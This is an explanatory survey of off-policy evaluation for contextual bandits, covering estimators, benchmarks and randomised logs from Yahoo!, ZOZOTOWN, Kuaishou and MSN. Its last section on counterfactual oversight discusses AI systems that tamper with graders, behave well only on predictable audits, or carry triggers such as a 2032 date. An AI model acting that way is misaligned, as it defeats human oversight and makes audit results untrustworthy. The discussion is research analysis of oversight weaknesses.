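*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, later compared this 0/1 coding with one that gives −1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. With epsilon-greedy exploration and the 0/1 coding, DR was significantly better than IPS on 136 datasets and significantly worse on 40. With the −1/0 coding, DR was better on 22 and worse on 85. So DR's advantage in training is less general than the 2011 results suggested, although with bagging, another exploration method, DR did better than IPS under both codings.

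A simpler approach beat both in all these comparisons. It fits a reward model by regression, weighting each event by its inverse propensity, and takes the action with the best predicted reward.

### Uneven logs and the SWITCH estimator

Uniform draws never produce the very uneven weights that make IPS unreliable on many real logs. Wang and colleagues designed their SWITCH estimator for such logs. It chooses a threshold τ and treats each action according to its importance weight w in that context. If w is at most τ, SWITCH uses IPS. If w is larger, it uses the reward model's prediction:

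V̂(SWITCH) = (1/n) Σᵢ { wᵢ rᵢ · [wᵢ ≤ τ] + Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · μ̂(a, xᵢ) · [w(a, xᵢ) > τ] },

where each square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0 this is the direct method, and with a very large τ it is IPS. A variant called SWITCH-DR uses DR instead of IPS for the small weights.

Suppose we use SWITCH with τ = 5 on the two-article log to evaluate showing B to everyone. SWITCH uses the model's prediction for frequent readers, whose weight of 10 exceeds τ, and the logged rewards for occasional readers. If the model correctly predicts 70% for frequent readers, the estimate is the correct 35% + 15% = 50%. If we use the bad model, which predicts 34%, the estimate is 17% + 15% = 32%.

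The analyst doesn't know how large the model's error is, so Wang and colleagues choose τ by assuming that the error is as large as the maximum reward. For each candidate threshold, they estimate the variance from the log and add the squared bias that such an error would cause, then take the threshold with the smallest total. This rule is very cautious about using the model. In the two-article example, it would use the model for frequent readers only if the log had fewer than about 13 visits.

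The experiments on SWITCH used ten UCI datasets. The logging policy chose labels at random, with probabilities from a logistic regression model trained on a distorted version of the data. The evaluated policy was another logistic regression classifier. Each dataset was treated as the whole population, so the policy's true value was known. The experiments drew 500 logs at each of several sizes, starting from 100 events. IPS and DR occasionally had enormous errors, so the squared error was capped at 1, which favours those two methods.

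SWITCH-DR did better than the other practical methods across the datasets, with some errors differing by several orders of magnitude. Choosing the threshold τ automatically worked nearly as well as choosing the best one in hindsight. On one dataset, the direct method was accurate for small logs, but IPS and DR became more accurate as the log grew. On another, the direct method did badly, and SWITCH-DR did about as well as IPS and DR.

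Wang and colleagues also added noise by replacing the reward with a coin toss half the time. SWITCH-DR's advantage grew, as we would expect, since DR doesn't reduce the effect of noise in the rewards.

In *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues used an uneven log to evaluate learning policies. The log came from 40,000 news articles with four top-level topics. To imitate a system that already works fairly well, they gave the correct topics 70% of the probability, plus a share of the other 30%. A learning policy's next choice depends on what it has seen, so the evaluator builds a simulated history by accepting logged events at random, with a higher probability for actions the policy favours. Their method also uses the rejected events in a doubly robust (DR) estimate and allows a little bias in exchange for longer histories. They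 report that it uses the data about ten times as efficiently as earlier methods.

### Ranking exploration algorithms on 533 datasets

*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* used the hidden-label design to compare algorithms that choose their own actions. It covers 525 classification datasets from the OpenML platform, five datasets in which an example can have several correct labels, and three with graded losses. Each algorithm went through the examples one at a time and saw only the outcome of its own choice. Its score was its average loss over the whole pass, including losses from exploring. All the algorithms used linear models.

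The table shows the number of datasets on which each algorithm was significantly better, minus the number on which it was significantly worse. It uses the −1/0 coding and covers 330 datasets that Bietti and his coauthors had not used to choose the algorithms' settings.

| Algorithm | How it explores | Against Greedy | Against epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | takes the action with the lowest plausible loss, like UCB | +7 | +68 |
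| Greedy | takes the action with the best prediction | | +54 |
| Cover-NU | randomises among policies trained to differ from each other | −10 | +57 |
| Bagging | randomises among policies trained on resampled data | −50 | +17 |
| Epsilon-greedy | chooses uniformly on 2% of decisions | −54 | |

Epsilon-greedy came last every time, but the order of RegCB, Greedy and Cover-NU depended on the conditions. With the 0/1 coding, RegCB's lead over Greedy grew to 64 datasets, and Cover-NU also overtook Greedy. Cover-NU came first when every algorithm was tuned separately for each dataset, though it had the most settings to tune.

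Uniform exploration seems to be the main reason. A version of epsilon-greedy that explores only among plausible actions beat the ordinary version on 37 datasets and lost on 2. Cover-NU, which has none, beat Cover with some uniform exploration on 159 datasets and lost on 10, although the two also estimated losses differently.

On most datasets, however, the differences were too small to be significant. RegCB and Greedy differed significantly on only 24 of the 324 held-out datasets with one correct label per example, and RegCB and epsilon-greedy on 75. Many of the datasets are small or simple, with 404 of the 525 having only two labels and 364 having at most 1,000 examples.

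Greedy's success is surprising because the greedy system in the previous section's example could get stuck on an action that always gave a reward of 0.5. Bietti and his coauthors suggest that varied contexts produce some exploration, since different actions have the best prediction in different contexts. Greedy did best on large datasets that were easy to classify.

The design of these experiments probably also helps the greedy method. If the features clearly separate the labels, each label is either right or wrong, so no action gives a steady reward of 0.5. The greedy method might do worse on a service where mediocre actions give a steady reward.

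### What the efficient algorithms leave in their logs

The bake-off also tested how useful each algorithm's log was for evaluating other policies. The policy under evaluation chose uniformly at random among the K labels, so its accuracy was exactly 1/K. IPS estimates from the logs of Greedy, RegCB and Cover-NU were poor. Logs from epsilon-greedy and Cover with uniform exploration gave better estimates, especially on datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Bietti and his coauthors conclude that accurate offline evaluation of a broad range of policies may require uniform exploration, even though such exploration usually makes the algorithm itself perform worse.

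Whether exploration makes an estimate more accurate depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose there are ten labels and a fixed classifier that is right 90% of the time. If the system always follows the classifier, every propensity is 1, and IPS estimates the uniform policy's accuracy as 0.9/10 = 9% instead of 10%. More data does not remove this error. If the system explores uniformly on 2% of decisions, the estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 1,000 examples, 0.7 with 10,000 and 0.2 with 100,000. Exploration therefore makes the estimate less accurate at 1,000 examples but more accurate at 100,000.

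The bias is small here only because IPS gives zero reward to labels the system never chose, which is correct for most of them. On a news site where readers click each of ten articles 5% of the time, the uniform policy has a click rate of 5%. IPS would estimate that rate as 0.5% from a log in which the site always showed its top choice. The bake-off may therefore understate how misleading such logs can be on a real service.

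### Language models and newer reward models

In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) applied the design to two small language models, the versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model reads a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. To create the log, Yuan sampled answers from the starting model's probabilities mixed with 10% uniform choice, and recorded only whether each sampled answer was right.

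Yuan then trained the model so that the probability it gave to the chosen option matched the recorded outcome. This is the direct method, with the language model as the reward model. The usual alternative is to train only on the logged answers that were correct. On 5,000 logged answers to bank customers' queries from the Banking77 dataset, the direct method was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than this alternative. With the smaller model, it was 1.5 points less accurate than training on all the true labels.

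Propensity weights made no difference on this log. In the 2011 experiments, the direct method did badly because a linear model couldn't fit the data. A language model can give the right option a probability close to 1, and when a model can fit the true rewards, the best fit is the same under any logging policy with coverage. So the earlier result is better read as evidence against poor reward models than against the direct method in general.

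Randomisation was still important for collecting the data. About 58% of the wrong answers in the main log were options other than the starting model's top choice, and a system that always took the top choice would never have recorded them. The evidence is limited because Yuan used one logging policy per dataset, often trained the baselines only once, and did not test DR.

In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) used all 77 labels of Banking77 as actions, along with a set of questions that has either 6 or 50 labels. They compared language models that choose the label directly with ordinary bandit algorithms that receive the text as a list of numbers from an embedding model. The ordinary algorithms were at least as accurate as the language models, at a fraction of the cost. The language models were Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

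Other recent work improves the reward model used in Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible model at random and takes the action with the highest predicted reward under that model. Bagging, which approximates this method, came fourth in the bake-off with linear models. *BFTS* (2026) uses decision trees instead and had the lowest regret on all four datasets in its main comparison, though a neural network beat it on images of digits. *PFN-TS* (2026) uses a pretrained network and had the lowest regret on six of eight datasets, with *BFTS* best on the other two. These results suggest that the bake-off's ranking partly reflects its use of linear models, but they cover far fewer datasets than the bake-off did.

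### Conditions missing from the labelled data

This design is still common. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it and live experiments as the two approaches used in recent work on recommender systems, and *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) uses it to test a new estimator. But it leaves out several problems found in real logs.

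The bake-off didn't test how algorithms handle change over time. Dudík and colleagues note that an offline evaluator is usually useful only when the future behaves like the past. The bake-off program guaranteed this by shuffling each dataset before the algorithms saw it. On a news site, the articles and the readers' interests can change within hours. The program also revealed each reward immediately, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a system updates its policy before slow feedback has arrived.

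Researchers can add noise, but they have to choose what kind. Yuan reversed the recorded outcomes with a known probability. With ten options and a 10% chance of reversal, the right option appears correct 90% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. These rates add up to 180%, so a model whose probabilities over the options must sum to 100% cannot match them all. Correcting for the known reversal rate recovered most of the calibration the model had with clean feedback. Operators of a real service seldom know how often their feedback is wrong, or whether it is wrong equally often for every action.

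The propensities are also correct, because the same program sets the probabilities, draws the label and writes the log. A researcher could deliberately record wrong ones, but the resulting bias would follow from the formulas for IPS and DR. How often real systems record wrong propensities, and for which actions, depends on their software and on the people who override it.

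## Randomised logs from news, shopping and video services

Yahoo!, Microsoft, the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZO and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have all randomised some of the choices their live services make. Their published results and datasets show how well the theory works in practice, where articles come and go, users return and editors override the software.

### Replaying the Yahoo! front page

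Li and colleagues studied the Today Module, the most prominent panel on Yahoo!'s front page. Human editors maintained a pool of about 20 articles and refreshed it hourly. The panel displayed four articles and highlighted one with a large picture. From 1 to 10 November 2009, Yahoo! chose the highlighted article uniformly at random for one group of visitors, which produced a log of about 40 million events.

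Li and colleagues wanted to evaluate algorithms that learn as they run, so that the choice for one visitor depends on what earlier visitors clicked. Their replay method feeds the log to the algorithm one event at a time:

1. Start the algorithm with an empty history.
2. Give it the visitor's features and the list of available articles from the next logged event, but not the article shown or the click.
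3. Let it choose an article.
4. If it chooses the logged article, reveal whether the visitor clicked, add the event to the algorithm's history and add the click to the total.
5. If it chooses a different article, discard the event and leave the algorithm's state unchanged.
6. Stop after keeping T events, and divide the total by T.

Yahoo! drew each logged article uniformly from K articles without regard to the visitor, so whichever article the algorithm chooses in step 3, it matches the logged one with probability exactly 1/K. Discarding mismatches therefore doesn't favour any kind of visitor or outcome. The first kept event has the same distribution as the algorithm's first visit in a live run, and given that event, the same holds for the second. By induction, every possible history of T events is as likely in replay as in a live run, so the average reward is unbiased even for an algorithm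 that learns.

With K articles to choose from, replay needs K logged events on average to get one match, so simulating T visits takes about KT logged events. With 20 articles, the 40 million events can simulate only about two million visits, which is too few to show how an algorithm would perform after ten million.

The proof assumes that the log never runs out. In practice, the method goes through all L events and divides the total reward on the matching events by their number, which is random with an average of L/K. For a fixed policy, this estimate is still unbiased. But a learning algorithm's average reward depends on how long it has been learning. Suppose its average click rate over T visits is 5% − 4%/√T. With 200 logged events and 20 articles, replay keeps about ten events, and the average at T = 10 is 3.74%. Because the number kept varies, the replay estimate averages about 3.68%.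 With millions of events, this bias is negligible.

### An unbiased estimate that never settles down

More data does not always make a replay estimate more accurate. Li and colleagues give an example with two actions, where the first always earns 1 and the second always earns 0. Each context is a coin flip, and the algorithm uses only the first one. If it is heads, the algorithm takes the first action forever, and otherwise it takes the second forever.

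The algorithm's expected reward is 0.5 per round, and because replay is unbiased, replay's estimates average 0.5 over many runs. But any single run gives either 1 or 0, so the error is always 0.5, however large T is. The algorithm itself causes this problem, so a live test would have it too.

Running the evaluation several times and averaging the results reduces the error. Dudík and colleagues point out that dividing the log into m parts and replaying each one separately shrinks the error in proportion to 1/√m. This is wasteful, because each run is only 1/m as long.

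Common algorithms are much more stable than the one in the example. Li and colleagues took more than four million random visits from a single day, kept each with probability one half, and replayed three algorithms on 100 such samples. The standard deviation of the estimated click rate was 2.4% of its average for epsilon-greedy and below 1.5% for two versions of the upper confidence bound method. These figures don't include variation between days.

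### Agreement with live tests

The real service did not meet several of the theorem's assumptions, so Li and colleagues also compared replay with live results. During the same ten days in November 2009, an existing algorithm served another group of visitors. Every five minutes it selected the article with the highest estimated click rate and showed it to everyone in the group. Li and colleagues replayed this sequence of choices on the random log. For articles with more than 20,000 live views, the offline and live click rates were very close, as were the overall rates on each day. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√T, as the theory predicts.

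To correct for repeat visits in this comparison, Li and colleagues counted consecutive views of one article by the same person as a single visit. A person in the live group kept seeing the same article until another overtook it, and may have become less likely to click it each time, while visitors in the random group usually saw something new.

Li and colleagues also tested three algorithms that learned from random traffic. One showed everyone the most popular article, another showed the most popular article in each of 18 age and gender groups, and the third predicted clicks from each visitor's features. During this test, business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page, and the logs didn't record when, so the offline and live click rates couldn't be expected to match. For each day, the researchers instead divided each algorithm's offline rate by its live rate and checked whether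 the ratio was the same across algorithms.

A regression of one ratio on the other had a slope of 1.02 for the two simpler algorithms, over 16 days in 2009, and 1.11 for the simplest and the most complex, over 18 days in 2010. Li and colleagues conclude that replay compares algorithms reliably even with business rules in place. The second slope suggests some caution, because the rules and other faults, such as delayed model updates, may have affected one algorithm about a tenth more than the other. A difference of that size could reverse the order of two algorithms whose click rates differ by a few percent.

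### Pools that change and logs that are uneven

The theorem also assumes a fixed set of K articles, while the Yahoo! pool changed every hour. Li and colleagues did not analyse this case formally but found that the estimates remained stable. Changes in the pool's size can bias the estimates. If the pool has 10 articles in the morning and 20 in the evening, replay keeps one in ten morning visits but only one in twenty evening visits, so each morning visit counts twice as much as an evening visit. For a fixed policy, an analyst can correct this by weighting each kept event by the size of the pool at the time. The problem was probably small at Yahoo!, where the pool always had about 20 articles.

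Replay also works on logs with unequal probabilities, but it must discard more events. In the two-article log, a policy that shows A to everyone would match 90% of frequent readers' visits and 10% of occasional readers'. To restore the original proportions of the two groups, replay must discard eight out of nine matches among frequent readers. It then keeps 10% of the log, compared with half of a coin-flip log.

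Dudík and colleagues measured this loss on a small share of a major website's search traffic from July 2011. The site had randomly chosen whether the top result would be a web link, news or a film, with recorded probabilities as low as 1/13. When they evaluated a fixed policy on test sets of about 20,000 events, replay kept about 900 events from each. Their doubly robust version, which allows some bias, kept about 13,000, and its estimates varied half as much between test sets. The direct method's estimates varied least but were about 21% higher than those from IPS.

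In *An Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Generalized Linear Models*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2012) argued that replay should become standard practice, and used Yahoo! data to show that models designed for yes-or-no outcomes did substantially better than linear ones. Yahoo! also released random logs to other researchers. Van Emden and Kaptein (2018) later used these logs in *contextual* to compare seven policies on 45,811,883 events, with articles entering and leaving the pool throughout. The comparison took less than a day of computing.

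### Two policies side by side at ZOZOTOWN

A uniform log can't show on its own whether the estimates made from it are right. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, by Saito, Aihara and colleagues, provides a way to check them. For seven days in November 2019, the fashion site ZOZOTOWN randomly assigned each recommendation to one of two policies. One chose three items uniformly, and the other chose three by Thompson sampling, which favours items that have drawn more clicks. The site ran this experiment in three campaigns:

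| Campaign | Items | Uniform policy | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 1.37 million records, 0.35% clicked | 12.17 million records, 0.50% clicked |
| Men's | 34 | 0.45 million records, 0.51% clicked | 4.08 million records, 0.67% clicked |
| Women's | 46 | 0.86 million records, 0.48% clicked | 7.77 million records, 0.64% clicked |

The table also shows that uniform choice lowered the click rate by about a quarter in two campaigns and by 30% in the third, but it covered only a tenth of the traffic. If Thompson sampling had served everyone, the site would have had about 4,200 more clicks in the week, an increase of just under 3%.

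Because both policies ran at the same time on the same site, researchers can use one policy's log to estimate the other's click rate and then compare the estimate with what actually happened. This table gives the typical error, in percentage points, when Saito and colleagues used samples of 300,000 uniform records to estimate the click rate of Thompson sampling:

| Campaign | True gap between the policies | IPS | Direct method | Doubly robust |
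|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Men's | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Women's | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

In the men's and women's campaigns, the errors of IPS and the doubly robust estimator were nearly as large as the gap between the policies, so an operator with only this much random data could not have been confident that Thompson sampling was better. No estimator was best in all three campaigns, since the direct method had the largest error in two and the smallest in the third.

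Chance may not explain all of the 0.16-point error for women's items. By the variance formula, IPS with 46 items and 300,000 uniform events should have a standard error of at most 0.10 points. Saito and colleagues assume that a click depends on an item and its position but not on the two items beside it, and acknowledge that this might be false. If attractive items draw clicks away from their neighbours, an item's click rate beside random items will differ from its rate beside the popular items that Thompson sampling selects.

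They also used the Thompson log to evaluate the uniform policy. IPS had errors of 0.05 to 0.08 points, and a doubly robust estimator that shrinks large weights reduced these to between 0.03 and 0.06. The best method also depended on the size of the log. In the campaign with all items, the direct method had an error of 0.08 points with 10,000 records, and IPS had an error of 0.19. With 300,000 records, the direct method's error was 0.10 and that of IPS was 0.05.

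An operator who doesn't know the true value can't be sure which of these estimators to use. An automatic rule for choosing the amount of shrinkage worked well in one direction but missed the best setting in the other. The dataset contains only two policies, so it can't show how well offline estimates would rank a long list of candidates.

### Random videos in a personalised feed

A shop can show random items from a list of 80 without much risk, but a video service has millions of videos, and most would not interest a given user. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, describe a compromise at Kuaishou, an app with more than 300 million daily users. They selected 7,583 videos, excluding advertisements and other spam, and more than 200,000 users. For about two weeks in April and May 2022, each time the app recommended a list of videos to one of these users, it had a fixed probability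 of replacing one randomly chosen video in the list with a uniform draw from the 7,583, without telling the user.

The published dataset has 1,186,059 random insertions for 27,285 users, with 12 kinds of feedback such as clicks, likes and viewing time. It also has about 322 million ordinary recommendations to the same users from that period and the two weeks before it. Random insertions therefore make up less than 0.4% of the total.

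This small share keeps disruption to users low, but it limits how well the data can be used to evaluate policies. If a policy picks the best of the 7,583 videos for each user, only one random insertion in 7,583 would match its choice, leaving about 156 usable events out of more than a million. The random data doesn't cover policies that recommend any of the app's other videos.

The data are more useful for testing reward models, since every random insertion helps measure a model's average error over all 7,583 videos. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) uses the dataset's ordinary recommendations for training and its random ones for testing. Only the paper's own method, which adds simulated recommendations to the training data, performed satisfactorily on the random videos.

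The random data comes mostly from heavy users. Gao and colleagues removed users who had seen fewer than ten random videos, which left less than 14% of the original group. Because the app inserted random videos with a fixed probability, people who watched more were more likely to reach ten. Kuaishou kept that probability secret for commercial reasons. Analysts can still use the random insertions alone, because each video was equally likely to be chosen for an insertion. But pooling them with the ordinary recommendations would require each video's overall probability of being shown, which the dataset doesn't provide.

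More recent systems use random data routinely. *ConAlign*, a 2026 design for a live video service, permanently runs a similar intervention. It draws a video uniformly from the full candidate pool and inserts it at a random position, bypassing all ranking and personalisation. The system trains one model on ordinary recommendations and a second, smaller one on random insertions. When the second model performs worse, training pulls it towards the first. Because the random stream is small, this reduces noise, but it also introduces some of the bias in the ordinary data.

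*ACT* (2025) randomises only pairs of items. On a small fraction of requests, the system draws two items at random from the candidates it has already nominated and shows them in prominent positions. To test a new scoring formula offline, the method finds which item in each pair the formula would rank higher and averages the recorded outcomes of those items. This wastes far less data than choosing among thousands of items. Shuffling a whole list would test complete rankings but could significantly worsen the user's experience. Because both items come from the nominated candidates, the results can't identify a good item that the nomination stage always leaves out.

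### Wrong probabilities and stale policies on MSN

Microsoft's Decision Service explored at a much higher rate, 33% on the MSN homepage. Its candidates were articles that editors had already selected for the page, so even a random choice was reasonable. In a two-week live test on one part of the page, the service raised the click rate by more than 25% over the editors' ordering. On another part with ten times the traffic, the increase was 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues report that sessions per user and average session length stayed the same or improved. At the media site Complex, which had only about 35,000 events a day, the lift was over 30%, though the daily figure ranged from 7% to 112%.

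These live tests measured how much the whole system improved the page. Agarwal and colleagues used a day of MSN data to find out how logging faults affect offline estimates. They randomly assigned 80% of the events to training and the rest to testing, introduced a fault into the training events, and trained a policy on them. They then compared the policy's estimated value on the two sets. With correct data, the estimates agreed to within 5%.

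| Fault in the training data | Factor between the two estimates |
|---|---|
| Overriding 10% of the actions | 3.0 |
| Marking the chosen action in the features | 8.7 |
| Deleting user demographics | 2.4 |
| Recording clicks on the two most popular articles early | 1.3 |
| Replacing browsing history in 20% of events | 1.2 |

An example shows how a few overrides can have such a large effect. Suppose there are 20 articles, and on 10% of visits editors replace the algorithm's choice with one particular story. The log records that story with the probability p of the article the algorithm had chosen. Whatever the probabilities are, 1/p averages 20 over the algorithm's random draws, because each article contributes p × 1/p = 1. An IPS estimate for always showing the editors' story therefore counts each overridden visit as 20 visits on average. The other 90% of visits are logged correctly, so the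 estimate comes to 0.9 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 times the story's true click rate.

The second fault is worse because a policy can learn to copy the marked action. The policy then matches every event in the log, so IPS adds up the click rates of all the articles instead of giving the rate of one article. A live system has no mark to copy because it hasn't chosen an action yet.

Even a correct log soon goes out of date on a news site, because articles and readers' interests change. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data and tested it on the next two. On the second day its click rate was 73% of that of a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day only 46%. MSN therefore trained its policy continuously and reset the learning rate every day, so that recent events had more influence. In a replay of one day's data, the new policy overtook the editors' ordering after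 65,000 events, or about a minute of traffic at 1,000 requests per second.

In another Microsoft application, the log showed the outcomes of actions the policy hadn't taken, without any randomisation. When a cloud machine stopped responding, the existing policy waited ten minutes before moving its work elsewhere. Whether and when the machine recovered showed engineers what would have happened with any shorter wait, and they estimated that a better policy would reduce wasted time by 19%. But once the new policy moves work sooner, the log no longer shows whether the machine would have recovered, so the system needs exploration to keep checking its decisions.

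### Estimating the probabilities afterwards

*Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, by Strehl, Langford, Li and Kakade, uses regression to estimate propensities for logs that lack them. The estimated propensity, p̂, is how often the system is predicted to have taken an action in a given context over the whole log period. IPS then divides rewards by p̂ or a threshold τ, whichever is larger.

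The method depends on several assumptions:

- Contexts and rewards come from the same distribution throughout the log.
- The recorded context includes everything the system used in choosing an action that might also affect the reward.
- The system's policies did not depend on the events used for evaluation.
- The system took each action of interest often enough in similar contexts.

The second assumption is the hardest to check, since the log may not record, for instance, the breaking news that guided an editor's choices.

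If p̂ is perfect, the threshold biases estimates downwards, as clipping does. Strehl and colleagues consider this error safe because a search for the best policy won't pick one merely because of a few huge weights. But the search can also miss a very good policy whose actions are rare in the log.

Errors in p̂ can make the estimate too high or too low, by up to the size of the error divided by τ. For example, if an action always earns 1 and has a true propensity of 0.06, but p̂ and τ are both 0.05, the estimate is 1.2 instead of 1, so an error of 0.01 in the propensity causes an error of 0.2 in the estimate. Lowering τ covers more policies but requires more accurate propensities.

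Strehl and colleagues tested the method on 64.7 million uniformly random events from the Yahoo! front page. The random data gave them the true click rate of a policy that always showed the most popular article. They then replayed a learning algorithm on the same data, kept only the events where its choice matched the article shown, and treated these as a log with unknown probabilities. The method's estimates were reasonably accurate over a wide range of thresholds, and overestimates were most noticeable at very small thresholds. Assuming instead that all articles had been equally likely to be shown gave a relative click rate of 2.4, when the true value was below 1.7.

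The method worked even though the learning algorithm's choices depended on earlier events in the log, which violates one of the assumptions. But so many articles passed through the pool over two weeks that each one's average probability of being chosen was tiny. Strehl and colleagues had to divide the log into periods with a constant pool and estimate the propensities separately in each.

The second test used a month of advertising logs with about 880,000 ads and 3.4 million web pages, but had no random data to check the results against. A policy that picked the ad with the highest prediction from ordinary regression chose implausible ads that the system had never shown on similar pages, and none of its choices matched a logged click. A policy that learned with estimated propensities and chose only among ads the system might have shown had an estimated click rate of 1.93%, compared with 1.54%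 for choosing among those ads at random.

The production system's actual rate was 2.13%. The learned policy may still have been better, because the threshold lowers its estimate, but the logged data were not enough to determine whether it was.

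## Labelling a random sample of an AI system's outputs

Operators can also let a system act normally and have people evaluate a random sample of its outputs, rather than randomizing some of its actions as the services in the previous section did. This suits tasks where no automatic signal, such as a click, records how well the system did. Someone has to read a legal summary or examine a proposed trade to judge it, and few operators can afford to have that done for every output. The sampled judgements measure how good the system's own outputs are, but learning how other outputs would have done still requires some randomness in the outputs themselves.

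### Counterfactual oversight

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's blog, describes a system that consults a person on only a tiny share of its decisions. Each time the system needs feedback, it does the following:

1. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%.
2. If the coin comes up heads, a person receives the context and gives feedback, possibly long after the system has acted.
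3. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say if it came up heads, and acts on that prediction.

At that rate, a group of machines making a million decisions a day would send a human reviewer about ten cases a day. The reviewer could spend hours on a choice that a machine had to make in a second.

Christiano calls this approach counterfactual oversight. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, quotes a version in which people label a random subset of the system's cases and the system keeps training on those labels. The draw comes after the system has made its decision, so any decision may become a training example. A system may do well on training data collected before release but badly on the cases it handles later, because the two can differ. A random draw from current decisions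 removes any systematic difference between the labelled cases and the rest.

### From the labelled cases to all cases

Let ℓᵢ be the loss a reviewer would assign to output i, for example 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Let Qᵢ be 1 if the draw selects output i, which happens with probability p, and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate of the total loss over all outputs is

L̂ = (1/p) Σᵢ Qᵢ ℓᵢ.

If the draw is independent of the output, Qᵢℓᵢ has expectation p·ℓᵢ, so the expectation of L̂ is the true total. This is Horvitz and Thompson's weighting with the same inclusion probability for every unit. The outputs may change over time and depend on earlier draws, as long as each new draw is independent of the output it applies to.

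The same step extends a regret bound from the labelled cases to all cases. Suppose a learning algorithm guarantees a cumulative regret of at most R on the cases whose labels it sees. Each decision counts towards this labelled regret with probability p, so the expected labelled regret is p times the expected regret over all decisions. Therefore

expected regret over all decisions ≤ R/p.

R covers only the labelled cases, so it is smaller, which partly offsets the factor 1/p. If R is of order √n for n labelled cases, a system with N decisions has a bound of order √(pN)/p = √(N/p). For a million decisions with 1% labelled, this is 10,000, ten times the 1,000 it would be if reviewers labelled everything. The bound covers only the total, so a system could satisfy it while making most of its mistakes in one week.

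### Dai's reading and the replies to it

Dai's post explains a proposal by Stuart Armstrong called the counterfactual oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. One danger with such a system is that its predictions could be self-confirming. For example, a forecast of a bank run could cause the run if people read it. In Armstrong's design, nobody reads the answer in some episodes, and only these episodes determine the oracle's score.

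Dai argues that, in machine-learning terms, this is online supervised learning. People write the correct answer without seeing the oracle's, training never stops, and the training episodes are chosen at random. He originally added that the oracle could not manipulate its score if its output during training went only to an automated comparison with the label.

Alex Turner objected that this comparison runs on a physical machine, which the oracle's output might affect. He thought making the grader hard to hack had the same weakness as confining a dangerous system in a box, because the system would still be looking for ways to do harm. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, would not optimise a model for such tampering. He saw the remaining risk as an inner alignment problem, meaning that the trained model might not pursue the objective used to train it.

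Dai then compared two models. One tries to give answers close to the label, and the other tries to get a low number out of the grading machine. They behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so designers can't use the labels from those episodes to distinguish them. He later noticed that even the first model might try to change the label itself. Designers would need a model that acts as if it had no influence on the label, which he called a rather unnatural kind of agent. He added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind.

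Another exchange was about whether training could produce a model that optimises for success in future episodes. A commenter named Ofer described an algorithm that randomises the model's parameters after every failure and leaves them unchanged after every success. He argued that, over a long run, the surviving models would be those that bring about future successes. He later withdrew this argument as it applied to gradient descent, but thought it might apply to evolutionary algorithms. Christiano said that most algorithms in use are known to optimise the reward within each episode, at least roughly. Evan Hubinger still found it plausible that a model would optimise for success in later episodes, because such models might be simpler or easier for training to find.

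These objections don't affect the estimate of total loss, which covers decisions the system has already made, whatever its motives. They do limit what a low measured loss implies about how the system will behave if it later gets an opportunity it didn't have during the sampled period.

### Predictable draws and wrong labels

The proof fails if the system can predict the draw. If reviewers checked every hundredth output, a system that kept count could behave well only on those, and the estimated failure rate would be zero however often it failed on the others. Weaker dependence between which outputs are checked and which fail causes proportional errors, as wrongly recorded propensities do. This dependence can arise even if the system has no strategy, for instance if reviewers skip long outputs and long outputs fail more often.

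The labels also have to be correct, because the estimate measures the loss that reviewers would assign. If 100 outputs in a million are failures, and reviewers recognise all of them but also wrongly flag 0.1% of the good outputs, the estimate averages about 1,100 failures per million. If they flag no good outputs but miss half of the failures, it averages 50 per million. Labelling more outputs would make either estimate more precise without correcting its error. Missed failures are probably the more serious problem when the system trains on the labels, because training then rewards bad outputs that look good to reviewers.

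The essay on Arbital also acknowledges that, under counterfactual oversight, a system with the goal of removing people from the loop would still have many ways to do it. The method also adds a point of failure, the prediction of what the reviewer would say, although Christiano considers this a minor addition to the existing ones.

### Failures too rare for the sample

Even with unpredictable draws and perfect labels, a random sample reveals little about rare failures. The variance of the estimate is

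Var(L̂) = Σᵢ ℓᵢ² · (1 − p)/p.

With 1,000,000 outputs, 100 failures and 1% labelled, the variance of the estimated number of failures is 100 × 99 = 9,900. The estimate averages 100, with a standard error of about 99. However, 37% of such samples contain no failures, and an analyst would then calculate both an estimate and a standard error of zero. But 10,000 labels without a failure rule out only a total above roughly 300, with 95% confidence. If 50,000 outputs were failures, the standard error would be about 2,200, or 4% of the number of failures.

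Rare failures also take a long time to correct. Christiano's *Active learning for opaque predictors* considers a predictor that errs only in a few strategically chosen situations. A label on just one of them would let the learning system rule out the hypothesis behind the errors. If reviewers label 1% of decisions at random, the predictor makes 99 such errors on average before one gets a label. If they label 0.001%, it makes about 100,000. Where a single error is irreparable, as in the setting that Liaw and Plaut study, even a label on the first error comes too late to prevent the harm.

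Some failures never occur in the sampled period. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton's team used small transformers, with one to four layers, to test ways of estimating the probability of events too rare for random sampling. Sophisticated methods that treat the model as a black box, including importance sampling, did better than methods that examine its internals, although Hilton expects methods that examine internals to be more promising.

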